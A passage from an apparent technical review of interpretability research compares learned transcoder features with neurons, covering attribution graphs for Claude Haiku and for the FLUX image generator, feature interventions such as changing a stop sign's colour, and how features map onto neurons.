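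Anthropic's companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to nine behaviours of Haiku, including how it gets from "Dallas" to "Austin". But Ameisen and colleagues found the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases, mostly because of the frozen attention. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph links the answer to a feature on the correct option, but doesn't show why the model attended to that option. Neuronpedia, an online platform for exploring features, now offers graphs by the OpenMOSS team that represent attention with sparse units too, so far for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

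In another case, the model refused a garbled request for malware. Almost all the nodes at the prompt's tokens were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

The graphs also show only active features by default, although inactive features can matter. In Haiku, for example, features for well-known names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question instead of declining, a researcher has to know about the suppressed features beforehand or find them by comparing a famous name with an invented one.

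The same blind spot appears in averages over many prompts. To rank connections in general, the researchers multiply the fixed weight between two features by how strongly they are active together:

average influence = weight × average(activation of s × activation of t) / average(activation of t)

This removes the many connections in the raw weights between features that never occur together. But if s always prevents t from becoming active, the two never occur together either, so the formula gives zero for what may be t's most important connection.

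### Learned features in diffusion models

Image generators run the same network at each denoising step with different activations, so researchers first had to decide how to handle the steps. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) lists the main choices in earlier work. Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each step, Surkov and colleagues reused one trained at a single step, and Huang and colleagues gave one autoencoder the step as an extra input. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses a single set of features for several blocks and all steps. Much of this work finds features for a concept and then steers or removes it, which doesn't require knowing how features affect each other.

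Mazur and colleagues estimated how features influence one another. They trained transcoders for 16 blocks of FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that makes an image in four steps. In these blocks the text and the image have separate MLPs and exchange information only through attention. Each graph of these influences explains a single feature at one position and one step, and building it takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on an H100 graphics processor.

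Averaged over 20 image features, 89.9% of the influence in the graphs came from the text side at the first step and 5.4% at the last. This is consistent with an intervention in which suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72.2% of images when done during the first two steps, but from none when done during the last two.

In the graph for an image feature that represents cats, one text feature has negative edges and is most active on the word "dog". The researchers suspected that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. Reversing this feature on 36 images made from dog prompts never produced a cat. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog from 29 images but produced only one cat. Combining the reversal and the suppression, at lower strengths, turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of images.

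The joint effect is far larger than the sum of the separate effects, as we would expect if the cat features can determine the image only after both changes. However, each single intervention was two to three times as strong as its counterpart in the joint one. Suppressing the dog features less strongly might have produced some cats by itself, and Mazur and colleagues say that the comparison doesn't fully isolate the suppressing feature.

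They also used a graph to fix a fault. The model tends to generate a red stop sign even when the prompt asks for a white one, because text features for "stop sign" activate an image feature for red. The table compares ways of choosing which features to suppress, on eight prompts with 30 images each. The last four rows add three more features to the red one. All figures are percentages.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
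|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| The red feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Plus three most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Plus three that stand out against a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Plus three most often active with the red feature | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Plus three from the graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

The graph did better than simple co-activation at producing the right colour, but the difference is not statistically significant. It also destroyed fewer objects. When it was used to turn a strawberry blue, the object was no longer recognisable as a strawberry in any of the 30 images. Presumably the features that make a strawberry red also help make it recognisable.

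For image features, the pruned graphs attribute 46% of the input to other features and 30% to errors. The researchers judged all these interventions by the final image, so the results show that the chosen features affect the image, but not that one feature changed another by the amount on the edge. The interventions also do not compare features with the network's own neurons.

### The dispute over neurons and features

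People find learned features easier to interpret than neurons in at least some networks. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments, with 481 participants, that tested whether people could spot a common visual pattern in the images that most activate a neuron or feature, and recognise it in new images. Participants did consistently better with features, and the gap grew in deeper layers. But both networks tested, ResNet50 and VGG16, are image classifiers, not generative models, and a recognisable pattern in what activates a unit is no evidence of how that unit affects others.

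Ameisen and colleagues found that features also scored higher than neurons on automated measures of interpretability, in both the research model and Haiku. They set the weaker neuron activations to zero to make the comparison fair.

Arora and colleagues list three problems with learned features: errors that nobody can interpret, features that split or are absorbed by others, and the cost of training a new set whenever the model changes. Ameisen and colleagues give examples of splitting and absorption. They looked for a feature that was active on all of a set of twelve prompts that Haiku continues with "during", but each feature was active on only some of them. A feature for American cities may also leave out New York and Los Angeles because more specific features represent those cities instead. Researchers then have to group features by hand. Mazur and colleagues left 38 of FLUX's blocks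 unexplained because they could not afford the transcoders.

Arora's group found that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for a reason and found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. Shabalin did the work as an Anthropic fellow and Piotrowski works there, so this challenge to replacing neurons with features comes partly from the company that developed attribution graphs.

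One method treats each gated neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. A strongly positive activation usually means that the gate and linear readings are both large and positive, so the positive unit's read direction is defined as the sum of the two sets of read weights, and the negative unit's as their difference. A feature counts as a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the same unit.

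In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, such features make up a minority of the dictionary but around half of all feature activations in late layers. They are much rarer in early layers. They also seem to be the more trustworthy ones:

- Two transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, trained identically except for their random starting weights, had about 20,400 features in common out of roughly 256,000. About 12,600 of these were neuron features.
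- The researchers compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to very small changes in the input. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Neuron features alone reached the same value, and all the others together only about 0.05.
- In one of the two training setups, features that did not match a neuron stayed fairly close to their random starting directions.

The second result is a reason to doubt transcoder graphs, since their edges depend on these responses and 0.3 is low even with every feature included. However, it comes from transcoders that each imitate a single layer, not from Anthropic's cross-layer ones. A feature could also fail to recur because training divided a real group of related concepts differently. The researchers mention this possibility but didn't test it. They also report that the other kind of transcoder had many recurring features that match no neuron.

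They also ran Gemma 3 4B with only its most active neurons. Without any adjustment this worked badly, as it had for Ameisen's group. After they trained a single linear correction on the output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders. The neurons still reconstructed the MLP output much less accurately, so accurate reconstruction is apparently not the same as preserving the model's behaviour.

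Neurons were much worse than features at detecting some narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that most activated each. The feature's text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the neuron's text almost never did. When Gemma translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings are active, while the transcoder has features for red that each combine a few neurons.

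How mixed a neuron looks also depends on which activations one examines. In an automated test, neurons were about as easy to interpret as features when judged by their strongest activations, but clearly harder over the whole range. Silencing a neuron changes its weak activations too, so looking only at its strongest examples can make a repair seem safer than it is.

All this evidence for neurons comes from language models. Shabalin and Piotrowski used base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, mostly on English text, while Arora's group relied largely on verb agreement. Colin's evidence for features comes from classifiers. These studies don't establish whether neurons or features better describe influence inside an image generator.

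### From a feature to particular neurons

A successful intervention on a feature doesn't identify which neurons to change. Mazur and colleagues run the transcoder in place of the MLP block during an intervention, and Ameisen and colleagues add the altered feature's output to the model. Neither method changes the original neurons' weights. An engineer could keep the transcoder running permanently, but that would add computation, and it would also introduce the transcoder's errors if it replaced the block.

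The translation is easiest for neuron features. The 28 neurons that add numbers in Llama-3.1-8B have matching features in public transcoders. Removing those features' contributions lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, close to the 24.1% that Feucht and colleagues got by silencing the neurons themselves.

Even then, the feature and its neuron do not match exactly. In one Gemma layer, a neuron feature is typically active only about a third as often as its neuron. If the feature causes a fault, silencing the neuron removes the fault, but also removes whatever the neuron does in the other two thirds of the cases where it is active.

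Other features are harder to translate. An autoencoder trained on neuron activations at least shows how much each feature contributes to each neuron. But *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (Nanda, 2023) found that the decoder weights of such an autoencoder were spread widely over the neurons of a one-layer model. If a feature adds 0.5 to each of four neurons per unit of activation, removing it when its activation is 2 means subtracting 1 from all four. When the feature is inactive, the neurons should stay as they are. A fixed reduction of the four neurons can't do both, because it would still apply when the feature is inactive and would weaken every other feature that uses those neurons.

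A transcoder feature is less directly tied to the neurons, because training only requires the transcoder to reproduce the block's output from its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski partly addressed this by initializing the encoder with the neurons' input directions. After training, 92% of features still had an encoder direction with a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron's, compared with 11% after random initialization, and reconstruction was only slightly worse. An engineer would then have a short list of neurons for most features, though a feature with a cosine of 0.5 to a neuron can still differ from it substantially.

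Cross-layer features are probably the hardest to translate into neurons, since no single neuron writes to several layers. In two public cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron (correlations of −0.59 to −0.93, depending on the layer and model). The researchers call this result preliminary, and they tested only how well features match the MLP's response to tiny changes, not the effects of an intervention. One could test whether a neuron feature can replace its neuron in a repair by silencing each in turn on the same prompts and comparing the activations of all later neurons, which takes two runs per prompt.
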